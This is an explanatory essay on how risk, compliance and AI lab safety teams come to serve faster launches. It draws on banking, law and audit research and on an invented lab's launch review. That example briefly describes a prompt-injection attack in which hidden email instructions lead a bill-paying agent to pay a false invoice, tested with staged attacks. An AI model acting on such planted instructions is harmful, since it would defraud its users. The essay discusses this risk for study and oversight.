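# How risk, compliance and safety teams come to favour faster deployment

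## What is an internal control function, and how can it come to serve speed?

An internal control function is a team inside an organisation whose job is to check, limit or approve what the operating side does. In a bank, the risk department limits how much traders and lenders can put at risk, and the compliance department monitors whether they obey the law. Internal audit examines whether those controls work. Some technology companies have ethics reviewers, who consider whom a product might hurt even if it is legal. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have safety teams that test a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it.

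Companies set up internal control functions, such as risk, compliance and safety teams, because people who stand to gain from a launch are poor judges of its dangers. But members of these teams work for the same company, and some come to share its commercial goals. This is usually called capture, meaning that the control function serves the goals of the people it should be checking. When the goal is to release products sooner, a captured team still holds meetings and writes reports, but the reports help speed up the launch.

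### The three lines

Many large organisations divide the work of managing risk using the three lines model, the current version of which was published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) in 2020. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product. They own the risk, which means they remain responsible for managing it even when specialists help. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance, security or quality, who lend expertise to the first line, monitor it and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board. In a mortgage bank, a loan officer approves the loan, a credit risk department sets the largest loan a given income can support and reviews a sample of the files, and an auditor checks whether the sampling would have caught a bad batch of loans.

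According to Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the model probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s and spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. This popularity is weak evidence that the model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also cites Arndorfer and Minto, who argued in 2015 that second-line staff are often too close to the people who seek profit and can adopt their appetite for risk. Another critic observed that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, without realising this.

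The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the IIA disagree less than their wording suggests about how independent a second line can be. The committee, the international body of bank supervisors, counts risk and compliance among the functions with a responsibility "independent from management" in its guidance *Corporate governance* (2026). The IIA says second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because they take part in management's decisions by supporting and challenging them. The Basel guidance mainly aims to separate risk staff from the units that earn the money, while the IIA is describing the closeness that remains after a company has done so. Internal audit can be more independent because it makes no operating decisions, but this also means it usually has no part in the decision to launch.

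AI developers came late to this scheme. In 2022, Schuett found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it, although the big companies seemed to have internal auditors. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, now sets out much the same division for developers of the most advanced models. One accepted way to comply is to have an executive with no responsibility for research or product development support and monitor risk management.

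### Advice, stop authority and the reporting line

A team with the right to advise can warn, recommend or ask for a delay. A team with stop authority can hold the release back until someone fixes the problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, does not count the right to advise alone as control. Its model is the rocket launch, where the controller polls every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, without anyone having to win an argument. The paper calls a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Still, the number of stops is a poor measure, since a good objection often changes the plan before anyone needs to block it. The paper prefers to count the decisions that changed after a challenge.

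Most risk managers start in a weaker position than the managers who run the operation. *Roles of Risk Managers* (van der Voort, de Bruijne and Steenhuisen, 2019) points out that they hold advisory staff posts and depend on those managers for their power. They also bring the regulator's rules into the company and may lobby the regulator for gentler rules on the company's behalf, so one scholar cited in the paper calls them "double agents".

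Formal power over a decision can be a required approval or only a veto. Suppose a chief risk officer sits on the committee that approves large loans. If every loan needs her approval, then when one turns bad she has to criticise a decision she helped to make. The Basel Committee reports that some banks therefore prefer to give the risk officer only a veto, which lets her block a loan without having to approve the others. An AI safety lead who must sign off on each launch is in the approver's position, and each signature gives her a little more motive to believe that the launches were sound.

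The reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's work, pay and promotion, determines how hard it is to use any of these powers. A safety team that answers to the head of product has to tell its own boss that the boss's launch must wait. The Basel guidance is meant to remove that pressure at the top of the risk department. The chief risk officer should report directly to the board or its risk committee, be able to meet them without executive directors present, and have no financial responsibility for any revenue-generating business. The board or the committee should approve her appointment, pay, budget and dismissal, and the bank should announce publicly if it removes her. Banks meet these expectations to varying degrees, and most of the expectations protect the chief risk officer, not the analyst several levels down.

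Frontier AI labs examine each model before release in a launch review. Alongside these reviews, they publish documents such as safety frameworks, which tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards or to a pause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, though a company may do things that its framework leaves out.

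A system card is the safety report a lab publishes with a new model, summarising its tests and their results. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can meet this requirement.

### Why speed is a legitimate goal

A manager can want to launch soon in good faith. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Delaying a model forfeits only part of that revenue, because older models keep selling, but it is still fair to ask what another month of testing would achieve. Anthropic is also legally required to consider the money. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing to sell shares to the public,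 it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose.

Competition gives even a cautious company a reason to hurry. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who oppose haste, concede that a lab that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

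If a product helps people, each month of delay also withholds a month of help from its users, and nobody writes an incident report about it. A reviewer whom the company judges only by accidents will learn to block too much, like a surgeon who keeps a good record by turning away the sickest patients. Some control staff go further and treat speed as part of their own job. Tavares Brewington, chief compliance and risk officer at the chipmaker Analog Devices, wants compliance to become "an engine of organizational agility". That ambition is compatible with honest checking, but it does mean that a team can move towards the business's goals openly and with good arguments.

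### One launch review, from first draft to signature

A launch that a sound review would have held back can go ahead in three ways. Management may have overruled the control function, launching despite the team's objections. Management may have dismantled the function by dissolving or splitting the team, or by taking away its staff, money or access. Or the team may have converted, which is the only one of the three that is capture in the strict sense. A converted team still exists but has adopted faster deployment as its own goal.

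Calder, an invented lab, plans to release an AI agent that reads a customer's email and pays the bills. In March the product team writes the first draft of the launch plan, with a list of risks and a release date of 1 June. A good safety team notices that the list omits the risk that a stranger could hide instructions in an email to make the agent pay a false invoice. The team asks for 200 staged attacks and sets the condition that Calder will not release the agent if more than two succeed.

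A team can be overruled this early, as when the head of product allows two weeks of testing instead of the six the team wanted, and the team protests in writing. A dismantled team never asks for the test, because the two engineers who could have built it moved to the product group in January. A converted team could build the test but chooses not to, reasoning that it would endanger the launch date and that Calder can watch for fraud once the agent is live.

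Suppose the test is included anyway, and in April nine of the 200 attacks succeed. If management is going to overrule the team, the team still reports nine. If management has dismantled the team, there may be no result, or the product team may supply one from attacks it wrote itself. Converted reviewers re-examine the nine successes and decide that seven were too contrived to count, leaving two, which is within the limit. They may be right, since some staged attacks are contrived. The sign of their conversion is that nobody checks the 191 failed attacks with the same care for ones that nearly worked.

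In May the safety team writes its report. The engineers need until July to repair the fault, so an honest report recommends releasing the agent in July. If management overrules the team, it does so after receiving that report. If management has dismantled the team, the report is a page long and comes from the one remaining analyst, who never had access to the final model. If the team has been converted to serving speed, it recommends a release on 1 June, to a tenth of customers first, with close monitoring after that. Labs use the term iterative deployment for releasing a system in steps and improving the safeguards as problems appear. The method is respectable, so the team can recommend it with a clear conscience.

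The launch meeting is in the last week of May. If the safety lead has stop authority and an honest report, Calder waits until July. If she can only advise, the chief executive listens, considers a rival's product due the same month, and approves the launch. If the company has dismantled her team, either nobody represents safety at the meeting or the head of product does. If she has come to favour faster deployment herself, her stop authority has no effect because she does not want to use it.

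The last step is sign-off. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment decision as documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead, and some rules, including the EU's, require developers to report those reasons. If management overruled the safety team, the file contains the team's objection and the chief executive's signature. If the team was dismantled, its signature is missing or comes from someone who was never in a position to judge. If the team itself has come to favour faster deployment, every signature is in place and the reasons read well because the safety team wrote them, so the file looks the same as one for a launch that really was safe.

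In all three cases, Calder's customers get the same agent with the same fault on 1 June, but the remedies differ. The authority to stop the launch would have helped a team that was overruled, and staff and access would have helped one that was dismantled, but neither remedy does much when the team agrees with the launch.

Real histories are less clear-cut than Calder's. Management may overrule a team for years, until the people who remain stop objecting, or it may dismantle one team and staff the next with people who never would have objected. A reviewer who thinks a launch is unwise but signs because she expects to lose has not converted, because she has not adopted the goal of speed, though her file looks the same as if she had. A team that approves quickly may also be right. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to find out what the team recommended while it still had the people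 and the access to judge, and those records seldom leave the company. This makes it hard to establish from the evidence on banks, aerospace, technology companies and AI labs how often conversion, rather than overruling or dismantling, explains what happened.

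## Why do risk and compliance staff come to see their job as helping the business?

Control staff can come to share the business's point of view without being bribed or threatened. They need managers to listen to them, and managers listen most readily to people who help. Many companies openly encourage this through the business partner role, in which a control function is expected to help the business reach its goals as well as check it. By 2004 official guidance recommended the role too. The COSO framework, an American guide, defined risk management as a strategic activity that contributes to the board's planning and decisions.

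A risk officer can work as a partner to the business without adopting its priorities, for example by helping to plan an acquisition and then advising against it. Sociologists have proposed several explanations of how partners might come to adopt those priorities. Most of their evidence comes from interviews in which people describe their own jobs, so it is a better guide to what staff believe than to what they approve.

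### Influence goes to people who are useful

For *Risk Management at Crunch Time* (2008), Anette Mikes studied the chief risk officers of fifteen large international banks through surveys and more than fifty interviews between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis. Every risk department had to be what she calls a "compliance champion", keeping up with new regulations, maintaining the bank's risk policies and assuring senior management that controls existed. At six of the banks, this work took up much of the chief risk officer's attention. A seventh officer had advanced risk models but little say in strategy. The other eight regularly took part in strategic decisions, and one of them was central to the decision to enter the Chinese market.

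Mikes classes four of these eight business partners as strategic controllers and four as strategic advisors. The controllers built models that adjusted each unit's profits for the risk it took, and persuaded the bank to use the results when allocating capital. Suppose two trading desks each earn $10 million a year, but one ties up $50 million of capital against possible losses and the other $200 million. The first earns 20% on its capital and the second earns 5%, so a bank that follows the controller's figures will expand the safer desk. The advisors trusted models less. They relied on long experience of what goes wrong in banking and challenged the assumptions behind business plans. Mikes describes the advisor as a "devil's advocate", so at least one kind of business partner is supposed to disagree with the business.

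Regulators had given all these officers formal authority, but their influence over the business depended on whether managers valued their advice. Some officers complained that large compliance projects created bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk. An ambitious risk officer therefore had good reasons to spend less time on compliance and more time with the business. The most involved officers commonly handed routine measurement and reporting to another senior risk officer, which gave them more time for the board but took them further from the daily checks.

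Mikes warned that too much emphasis on advising might weaken a risk department's ability to police the business, but her study cannot show whether it did. She judged the officers' involvement from their own answers and did not count the loans they refused or the plans they changed. She also declined to link the different roles to the banks' losses, because the crisis was still unfolding. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin later examined how banks' use of derivatives changed after they appointed chief risk officers.

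One bank's experience shows why risk staff might want to be useful to the business. *The role of roles in risk management change* is a case study of a large Italian bank, given the pseudonym Banca Valle, that set up a risk department in 2000. The department's experts sent detailed monthly reports to a risk committee, but the directors got only two or three pages of minutes, which they could read in the board secretary's office with no one to explain them. The experts also supplied figures to the management accountants, who combined them with profits to show how much each unit earned for the risk it took. The accountants presented those results to the board every quarter, and the directors took notice. The head of the risk department recalled that he "had to invent an engaging way to attract managers' attention to risk".

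Staff at such a bank would soon learn that directors notice a risk once someone has connected it to profit. That can be an improvement, since the directors did start to discuss risk regularly. But staff may neglect risks that they cannot easily express in money. One bank's history cannot show how often this happens, and the case study contains no claim that Banca Valle's risk staff stopped raising objections.

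Keeping a distance from the business also has drawbacks. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others. Some risk staff let the boundary between themselves and the business blur so that they could influence its decisions. Others built a separate department around elaborate measurements, which made them more independent but left them with little to contribute on strategic risks that nobody could measure.

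Control staff seek out the business because they want to be useful, but this alone does not predict whether they will come to see their job as helping it. That depends more on what managers want from them in return.

### Cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Working closely with the business makes an old conflict of loyalty more acute. Van der Voort and colleagues cite the description of risk managers as "double agents" and point out that public values and company values seldom clash while both remain abstract. Everyone at a bank favours responsible lending, but the values clash when a risk manager has to set the largest loan that a given income can support and defend that figure to both the regulator and the sales staff.

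For *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs* (2000), a study of how company lawyers handle a similar conflict, Nelson and Nielsen interviewed 42 in-house lawyers at 22 large American corporations in the 1990s. They classed 17% as cops, who gave only legal advice, monitored compliance and were willing to say no. Half were counsel, who usually mixed legal advice with some advice on business or ethics. The remaining third were entrepreneurs, who advised on business decisions and promoted the legal department's services to managers.

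One entrepreneur, the general counsel of a holding company, loved raising money and buying companies and preferred to avoid anything "negative", such as criminal investigations. He said an older colleague had once been "the conscience of the company". That role had made the colleague unpopular, and he thought the company no longer needed it much.

Thirteen of the 42 lawyers admitted that the need to promote their services affected the way they gave legal advice. One explained that managers who see lawyers as cops will take their business elsewhere or "operate in the dark without lawyers". Lawyers can't prevent much if nobody consults them, so they may have to soften their advice to be able to give any.

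Managers could also choose which lawyer to consult. At a financial company that Nelson and Nielsen call Alphacorp, one manager went to a particular lawyer when he wanted "empowering" solutions, and said he could easily find others who would tell him why he couldn't do things. For example, he had wanted to create a subsidiary that could be more commercially aggressive than its parent. Earlier legal advice was that the law did not allow it, but his preferred lawyer found a way. If enough managers choose like this, the cooperative lawyers get the important work and the strict ones lose influence. The department can then become more helpful to the business even if none of its lawyers has changed their mind.

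Some people do change, though. An employment lawyer at Alphacorp had worked for a public interest organisation, and recognised that she had "switched sides". She insisted she could still protect employees' rights, and had made this a condition of taking the job. But she said her values had changed somewhat during her time at the company, which she put down partly to getting older. She is probably the study's closest example of personal conversion, but her case is ambiguous.

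The percentages are rough at best. About half of the 42 lawyers worked at Alphacorp, and Nelson and Nielsen classed anyone who did not clearly fit another type as counsel. A lawyer could qualify as an entrepreneur by giving business advice and promoting the legal department, without having approved anything a cop would have blocked. Nelson and Nielsen suspect that entrepreneurs had become more common since the 1960s and 1970s, but they had no direct data on change over time.

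Other evidence suggests that the lawyers were not simply captured by the business. Only 12 of the 42 would consider moving to the business side, and most still thought of themselves as lawyers first. Closeness to managers could even help an objection succeed. An Alphacorp executive believed the company should tell an outside firm about its negotiations with another corporation, but the president of his subsidiary flatly refused. The executive went to a lawyer, who worked the issue into a memo on a related matter, and the company eventually disclosed the talks.

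The lawyers' restraint is harder to interpret. Almost all of them could imagine going over management's heads to stop a deal, but few could remember doing it. They may have fixed most problems early, or they may have stopped looking for reasons to object. Lawyers are also an imperfect model for safety reviewers, because their profession teaches them to adopt a client's objectives, while a company hires safety reviewers partly to question its objectives.

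### How managers' concerns change what a rule means

A reviewer can also come to favour the business while believing that she is applying the rules. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations reinterpret the laws meant to constrain them. In her account, vague laws leave employers to work out what compliance means, and employers tend to respond by creating procedures that visibly show respect for the law. The people who run those procedures then determine what the law means in practice.

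Edelman, Erlanger and Lande (1991), in *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints*, interviewed the people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large employers in the American Midwest. Broadly, the tests under American law are whether an employer treated someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex, or used a rule that disadvantaged a protected group without a business need for it. All ten complaint handlers said they did not use these tests. They asked instead whether the employee had been treated fairly, and often concluded that the real problem was bad management or a personality clash.

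In one case, an employee complained of sexual harassment. The complaint handler decided that harassment "had nothing to do with it", because the man was putting down everybody, not only women. The handler brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. This may have made the office more pleasant, but it treated a question about the employee's rights as one about teamwork. Another employer dismissed a man for sexual harassment but told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there, so they learned nothing about what the company would punish.

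The complaint handlers sometimes helped employees who would have lost a lawsuit, and six of the ten said they usually finished a case within two weeks, far faster than a court could. Two leaned towards making the employer prove that it had done nothing wrong. But nine said avoiding litigation was a major reason for having the procedure, and all ten described attention to equal opportunity as good management. They saw little conflict between the law's purpose and the employer's, so they could easily serve the employer while believing that they were also serving the law.

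Edelman and colleagues could not tell how often this reasoning hid real discrimination. Their sample was small and not random, they relied on the complaint handlers' own accounts, and they had no independent way to judge the complaints. Frank Dobbin, a Harvard sociologist, reports in a summary published by UMass that companies rarely punish managers accused of discrimination, and that the share of minority men and women in management falls significantly after employers create grievance procedures. These findings fit Edelman's account, but they do not show what the complaint handlers were thinking.

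Outside enforcement gives control staff a reason to exist that does not depend on pleasing managers. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* (1998), describe what happened when enforcement weakened. During the 1970s, active federal enforcement led American employers to hire specialists in anti-discrimination law. The Reagan administration cut enforcement in the early 1980s, but many of the specialists' programmes survived under the new name of diversity management because the specialists could defend them as good for business. This new justification also made it easier for employers to redefine the programmes' purpose.

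Reinterpreting rules is the mechanism that comes closest to conversion in the strict sense. Staff still work hard and believe in what they do, but their idea of a rule's purpose has moved towards what the business wants.

### Goal displacement, decoupling and co-optation

Three older theories often come up in discussions of capture, and they predict different things. Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* described what sociologists now call goal displacement. An organisation trains and rewards its staff for following rules, until they treat the rules as the goal and forget what they were for. A safety reviewer might then insist on a complete set of forms but never ask whether the product was dangerous. The theory predicts that review will become an empty formality, and usually a slow one. A team would come to favour speed only if the rules rewarded speed, for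 example by requiring reviewers to finish within ten days. The essay makes a general argument about bureaucracies and doesn't measure how often goal displacement happens.

In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued instead that organisations adopt departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, and then keep them separate from the real work, a practice called decoupling. In van der Voort and colleagues' summary of the argument, a greater need to appear accountable can widen the gap between what an organisation reports and what it does. A company might set up a safety board to satisfy its regulator and investors, then schedule the board's meetings after the launch decisions. Even if every member were sceptical of the launches, it would make no difference. Decoupling therefore also predicts an empty formality, but it doesn't require anyone on the board to change their mind.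 Its weakness is that it explains little about the staff themselves, who may resent being ignored and try to gain real influence.

Philip Selznick's theory of co-optation comes from *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in the American South. The agency faced powerful local farming interests, so it gave the region's agricultural colleges and their allies a role in running its farm programme. This won their support, but they also gained influence over the agency and shifted its policies in favour of established farmers.

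In Selznick's case, the co-opted outsiders changed the organisation that had invited them, although people often use "co-opted" to mean that the newcomer gives in. The outcome depends on how much power the newcomers get. Selznick distinguished sharing real power from sharing only the public responsibility for decisions. A safety lead who joins a launch committee with real power may make its decisions more cautious. If she shares only the responsibility, she has to defend launches that she could not have stopped, and may come to believe her own defence. The evidence is a single case in which outsiders joined a public agency, so it is only suggestive about a company's own employees.

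### From needing access to a new idea of good work

These mechanisms can follow one another, although each researcher observed a different part of the process and none followed a single team through all of it. In her first months, a new safety reviewer at Calder, the invented lab whose agent pays customers' bills, might learn about products only after their release dates are fixed, when her objections come too late to change much. She asks to join the planning meetings, and the product managers agree because she is good at suggesting fixes. For a while her reviews improve, and she finds faults in March that she would previously have found in May.

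The managers then start asking for her by name. She notices that a colleague gets fewer reviews for being stricter. She begins to phrase her objections as ways to make the launch succeed, which works better than telling people to stop. So far she may not have let anything dangerous through, and Calder's products are probably safer than if she had stayed out of the meetings.

Next, her understanding of the safety rules changes. When an agent failed a test, she used to ask whether the failure made it unsafe to release. Now she asks how Calder can manage the failure after release, much as the complaint handlers Edelman studied treated discrimination claims as management problems. This is the right question when monitoring can deal with the fault, but if she asks it every time, no test result can count against a launch.

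Finally, her idea of a good month changes. In her first year it meant finding a serious fault before customers did, but now it means that three products went out on time and nobody complained. She no longer feels that she is serving two sides, because she no longer sees a difference between what safety requires and what the product managers want.

The process can stop at any stage. She might have a manager who values her objections, or everyone might remember why the tests exist after a serious accident. It may also never start if Calder's managers want her signature only to satisfy outsiders, because they then have no reason to let her into the planning meetings. She will keep writing critical reports, but nobody will use them. She is more likely to come to see her job as helping the business when managers want her help as well as her signature. The access that would make her reviews matter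 also exposes her to the pressures that could change her mind, so keeping a safety team away from the business would reduce those pressures but also limit the team's influence.

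## How do pay and careers change what a reviewer will block?

A reviewer can take a strict view of her job and still approve too much, because customers and the company suffer most of the harm from a dangerous launch, while she has to face the product managers herself if she blocks a safe one. Those managers may also have a say in her next promotion.

### Two thresholds

A simple model shows how a reviewer's interests can differ from her organisation's. Let p be the chance that a launch causes serious harm, H the total loss to everyone harmed, and D the loss from delay. The organisation should block the launch when p × H exceeds D, which means when p is greater than D/H. The reviewer personally loses h if she approves a launch that turns out badly, and d if she blocks one. If she thinks only of herself, she blocks when p is greater than d/h.

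Suppose serious harm would cost the organisation 500 (H) and the reviewer 10 (h), and a delayed launch would cost the organisation 5 (D) and the reviewer 2 (d). The organisation should block any launch with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, but the reviewer blocks only those above 20%. Only the ratios D/H and d/h matter, so the organisation's costs could be in millions of dollars and the reviewer's in months of salary.

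At the invented lab Calder, the reviewer might put the chance of serious fraud through the bill-paying agent at 5%. The expected harm is 25, five times the cost of delay, so Calder should wait. But her own expected loss is only 0.5 if she approves and 2 if she blocks, so she approves. She can write the 5% in her report and call it acceptable. Without anyone lying, any launch with a chance of serious fraud between 1% and 20% can pass the same way.

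It will probably take years for experience to correct her. At a 5% risk, nineteen launches in twenty do no serious harm, so if Calder makes two such launches a year, the first disaster will take ten years on average. Over those twenty launches, Calder saves 100 by avoiding delays and loses 500 to the disaster. By then the reviewer may have a different job. If she had blocked a launch, she would have struggled to show that she was right, because nobody would know what it would have done.

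Changes in her job can move her threshold a long way in either direction:

| Change | h | d | She blocks above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Half of all serious harms appear after she has left | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Five people sign, and share the blame equally | 2 | 2 | Never blocks |
| A bonus for launches doubles the cost of blocking | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| The company holds her personally responsible for harm | 50 | 2 | 4% |
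| Product managers lose their say in her promotion | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |

The correction can go too far. If h rose to 1,000, the reviewer would block anything above 0.2%, including launches the company should make. The model also leaves out conscience, which gives a reviewer who cares about the customers a higher h regardless of her contract.

A reviewer who approves for these reasons has not converted, and may privately wish that someone else would stop the launch.

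### What happens when pay changes

The best evidence that reviewers' reports depend on what they personally stand to lose comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports, but it gave most audits only a cursory look. An auditor therefore risked losing a client by reporting too much pollution (a high d in the model) and had little to fear from reporting too little (a low h).

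*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old audit system. In the other, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could not choose or dismiss its auditor. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

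Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke, and put 73% just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

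Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that did not pay them. This suggests that the auditors had not come to see pollution as the plants did, because they would then have taken that view everywhere. They were able to report the truth and did so when it suited them.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not separate the effect of ending the auditors' dependence from the effect of checking the auditors' work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered too, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The auditors were also outside contractors taking readings that somebody else could repeat. Another team could likewise rerun Calder's 200 staged attacks, but it could not measure whether a reviewer was right to judge nine successes tolerable.

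Pay may also affect the reviewer's estimate of p. Cole and colleagues (2011) compared three pay schemes in an experiment with loan officers. One scheme rewarded them for each loan they made, another only for loans that performed well, and a third also penalised them for defaults. Officers on the first scheme made more loans, of lower average quality. The schemes also affected how the officers assessed risk. If a safety reviewer similarly persuades herself that a 5% risk is 0.5%, she will approve the launch in good faith, because her estimate falls below the company's 1% threshold. Such a change in belief is closer to conversion than anything the Gujarat auditors did. Unlike safety reviewers, however, loan officers are front-line staff whose job is partly to make loans.

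Pay can also show how much power a control function has. Before the financial crisis, many American lenders sold their subprime mortgages to investors, who bore the losses when borrowers defaulted. The lenders therefore had less reason to check borrowers carefully. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) found in *Financial regulation and securitization* that stronger risk departments partly offset this problem. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) explains that the 2009 study measured strength as the risk manager's share of the total pay of the lender's five best-paid executives. Lenders with a higher share had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

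This may mean that well-paid risk managers had the standing to refuse bad loans, which would lower d. But a cautious lender might both pay its risk manager well and make safer loans, in which case the pay itself would have no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli raise the same problem with bank risk management in general. A high salary also gives the risk manager more to lose in a quarrel with the chief executive.

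Economists also disagree about how to measure lenders' carelessness. A common method is to compare borrowers just above and just below a credit-score cutoff, and treat a jump in defaults at the cutoff as a sign that easy resale made lenders careless. Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* argues that lenders adopted the cutoffs because of guidelines from the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the jump is not evidence that resale made them careless. This objection weakens the case that powerful risk managers were correcting for the effects of resale, but it doesn't refute the link between pay and defaults.

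### When reviewers own part of the company

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which give a reviewer a small part of the company's gains and losses. In the model, a large enough shareholding moves her threshold towards the one that suits shareholders. If shareholders bear the whole cost of delay and all 500 of the harm, that threshold is 5/500, or 1%, and owning shares makes her stricter. But if most of the harm falls on strangers and shareholders bear only 20 of it, the threshold rises to 5/20, or 25%, and she becomes more lenient. Owning shares should therefore make reviewers more careful about faults that would ruin the company than about faults that would mainly hurt other people.

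Stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, are more one-sided. The holder gains if the share price rises above the fixed price, but once the shares are below that price, she loses nothing more if they fall further. Options may also give employees a reason to keep quiet about false accounts, because these usually make the shares look more valuable than they are.

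Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for signs that companies take advantage of this. They studied 784 shareholder actions over alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. According to CFO, a business publication, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at a control group. Posner (2016) reports that, among the accused companies, the grants averaged 1.37% of shares where an employee had blown the whistle and 2.44% where nobody had.

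Fortune (2017) was too confident in saying that the tactic "seems to work". Companies might have granted more options because they were growing fast, and employees might not have reported fraud because they didn't know about it. A published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, describes the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and calls for research to rule out other explanations. Large grants may even bring closer scrutiny. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) interprets its findings as signs that monitors paid more attention to the quality of a company's accounts when its ordinary staff received a lot of equity.

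### Equity and exit terms at AI labs

None of these studies covered reviewers at AI labs, so they cannot show how many launches a safety researcher lets through because of her pay, or whether her shares make her lenient. Someone would have to compare how reviewers with different shareholdings judged similar launches, but labs do not normally publish the shareholdings or the individual judgements. People who choose safety work may also care less about money than Gujarat's auditors did.

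The sums at stake are large. In *AI liquidity*, Wilson (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI had held at least eight share sales, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. By June 2026 it was planning another at a valuation of $730 billion.

The price of the shares may matter less to a reviewer than the risk of losing them. Companies usually grant equity in stages, called vesting, and an employee who leaves generally forfeits any unvested shares. Suppose Calder's reviewer has $3 million in shares, half of them unvested. If delaying a launch reduces Calder's value by 1%, her shares lose $30,000 in value. If Calder dismisses her, she loses $1.5 million. Even a 2% chance of dismissal would therefore give her an expected loss of $30,000, as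 much as she would lose from the fall in the share price.

Regular share sales let a reviewer turn her shares into cash before a dangerous product does any damage, so she has less to lose from approving it. But the cash also makes her less dependent on her job, so she can more easily risk annoying her managers.

Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or signed and broke it. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the restriction existed. The news site Vox described these terms in May 2024, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. Some employees had only a week to decide whether to sign, according to Gizmodo.

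Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision allowing it to, which he said should never have been there (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit documents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism. Quartz reported that OpenAI also promised to drop the ban from its standard exit papers, but kept it for people whose agreements bound both sides.

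The old terms made it expensive to resign and then explain why, though they did not directly penalise anyone for blocking a launch. That expense matters most to reviewers who can only advise, because management has more reason to listen to them if they could leave and tell the public what they know.

Since the change, staff can criticise OpenAI after leaving without risking their vested shares, but they can still be fired for sharing information. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a legal policy specialist, who says their protection is probably limited because California law covers employees who report to the government or within the company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press.

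The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* includes OpenAI's response to that claim. When Nolan wrote, it was not publicly known exactly what the researchers had shared, and OpenAI said it dismissed them for how they handled sensitive information, not for trying to stop a launch. Their former colleagues may still conclude that objecting has become riskier, because a reviewer has to estimate d, and what happened to her colleagues is some of the best evidence she has.

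## Did chief risk officers make banks safer?

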